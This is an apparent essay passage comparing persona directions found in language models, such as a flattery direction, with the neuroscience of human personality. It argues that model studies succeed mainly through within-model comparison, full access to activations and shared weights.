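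If someone trained 783 models separately and correlated the strength of activation number 512 with flattery, they should expect to find no correlation, because that activation has a different function in each model. The result would look just like the missing correlations for the Big Five, even if every model had a direction that controlled flattery. Human brains are easier to compare by location, since the visual cortex is at the back of nearly everyone's head.

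A better study would find the flattery direction in each model separately, then test whether the models whose usual state lies further along their own direction flatter more. The same design might work for people. Hilger and Markett point out that researchers can't assign personalities but can control the situation someone is in. Researchers could make each person anxious and then calm, find that person's own anxious pattern, and test whether people whose resting activity is closer to their anxious pattern are higher in neuroticism. This would allow for degeneracy, because people's patterns wouldn't have to match. The study would need long scans of each person, and neuroticism might depend on how easily people enter the anxious state rather than on their resting activity.

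### Which advantage matters most?

Results for models are striking while those for brains are weak, probably mostly because researchers are asking an easier question about models. Persona directions show what changes when one model changes character, while most personality neuroscientists ask why one person differs from another. Neuroscientists also do fairly well when they compare a person with themselves. Açıl and colleagues, for example, could nearly always tell whether a person was judging someone's character or counting syllables. When the comparison is between models, nobody can yet use persona directions to explain why gpt-oss-20b resists personality changes that are easy to make in Qwen.

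Better access explains nearly all of the remaining difference, including models' entire advantage on the test of control. If researchers could only record a blurred average over thousands of activations, as a brain scanner does with neurons, they might still detect that a model was flattering someone. But they couldn't add the flattery direction and watch the flattery increase, so they would have only correlational evidence.

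Shared weights help researchers reuse a direction more than they help them find it. Even if every copy of Qwen had different weights, Lu and colleagues could still have extracted an axis from any one of them, but they would have had to start again for the next. Because the weights are shared, another laboratory can download the same model and test the same direction, whereas a pattern from one actor's brain is useful only while she is willing to return.
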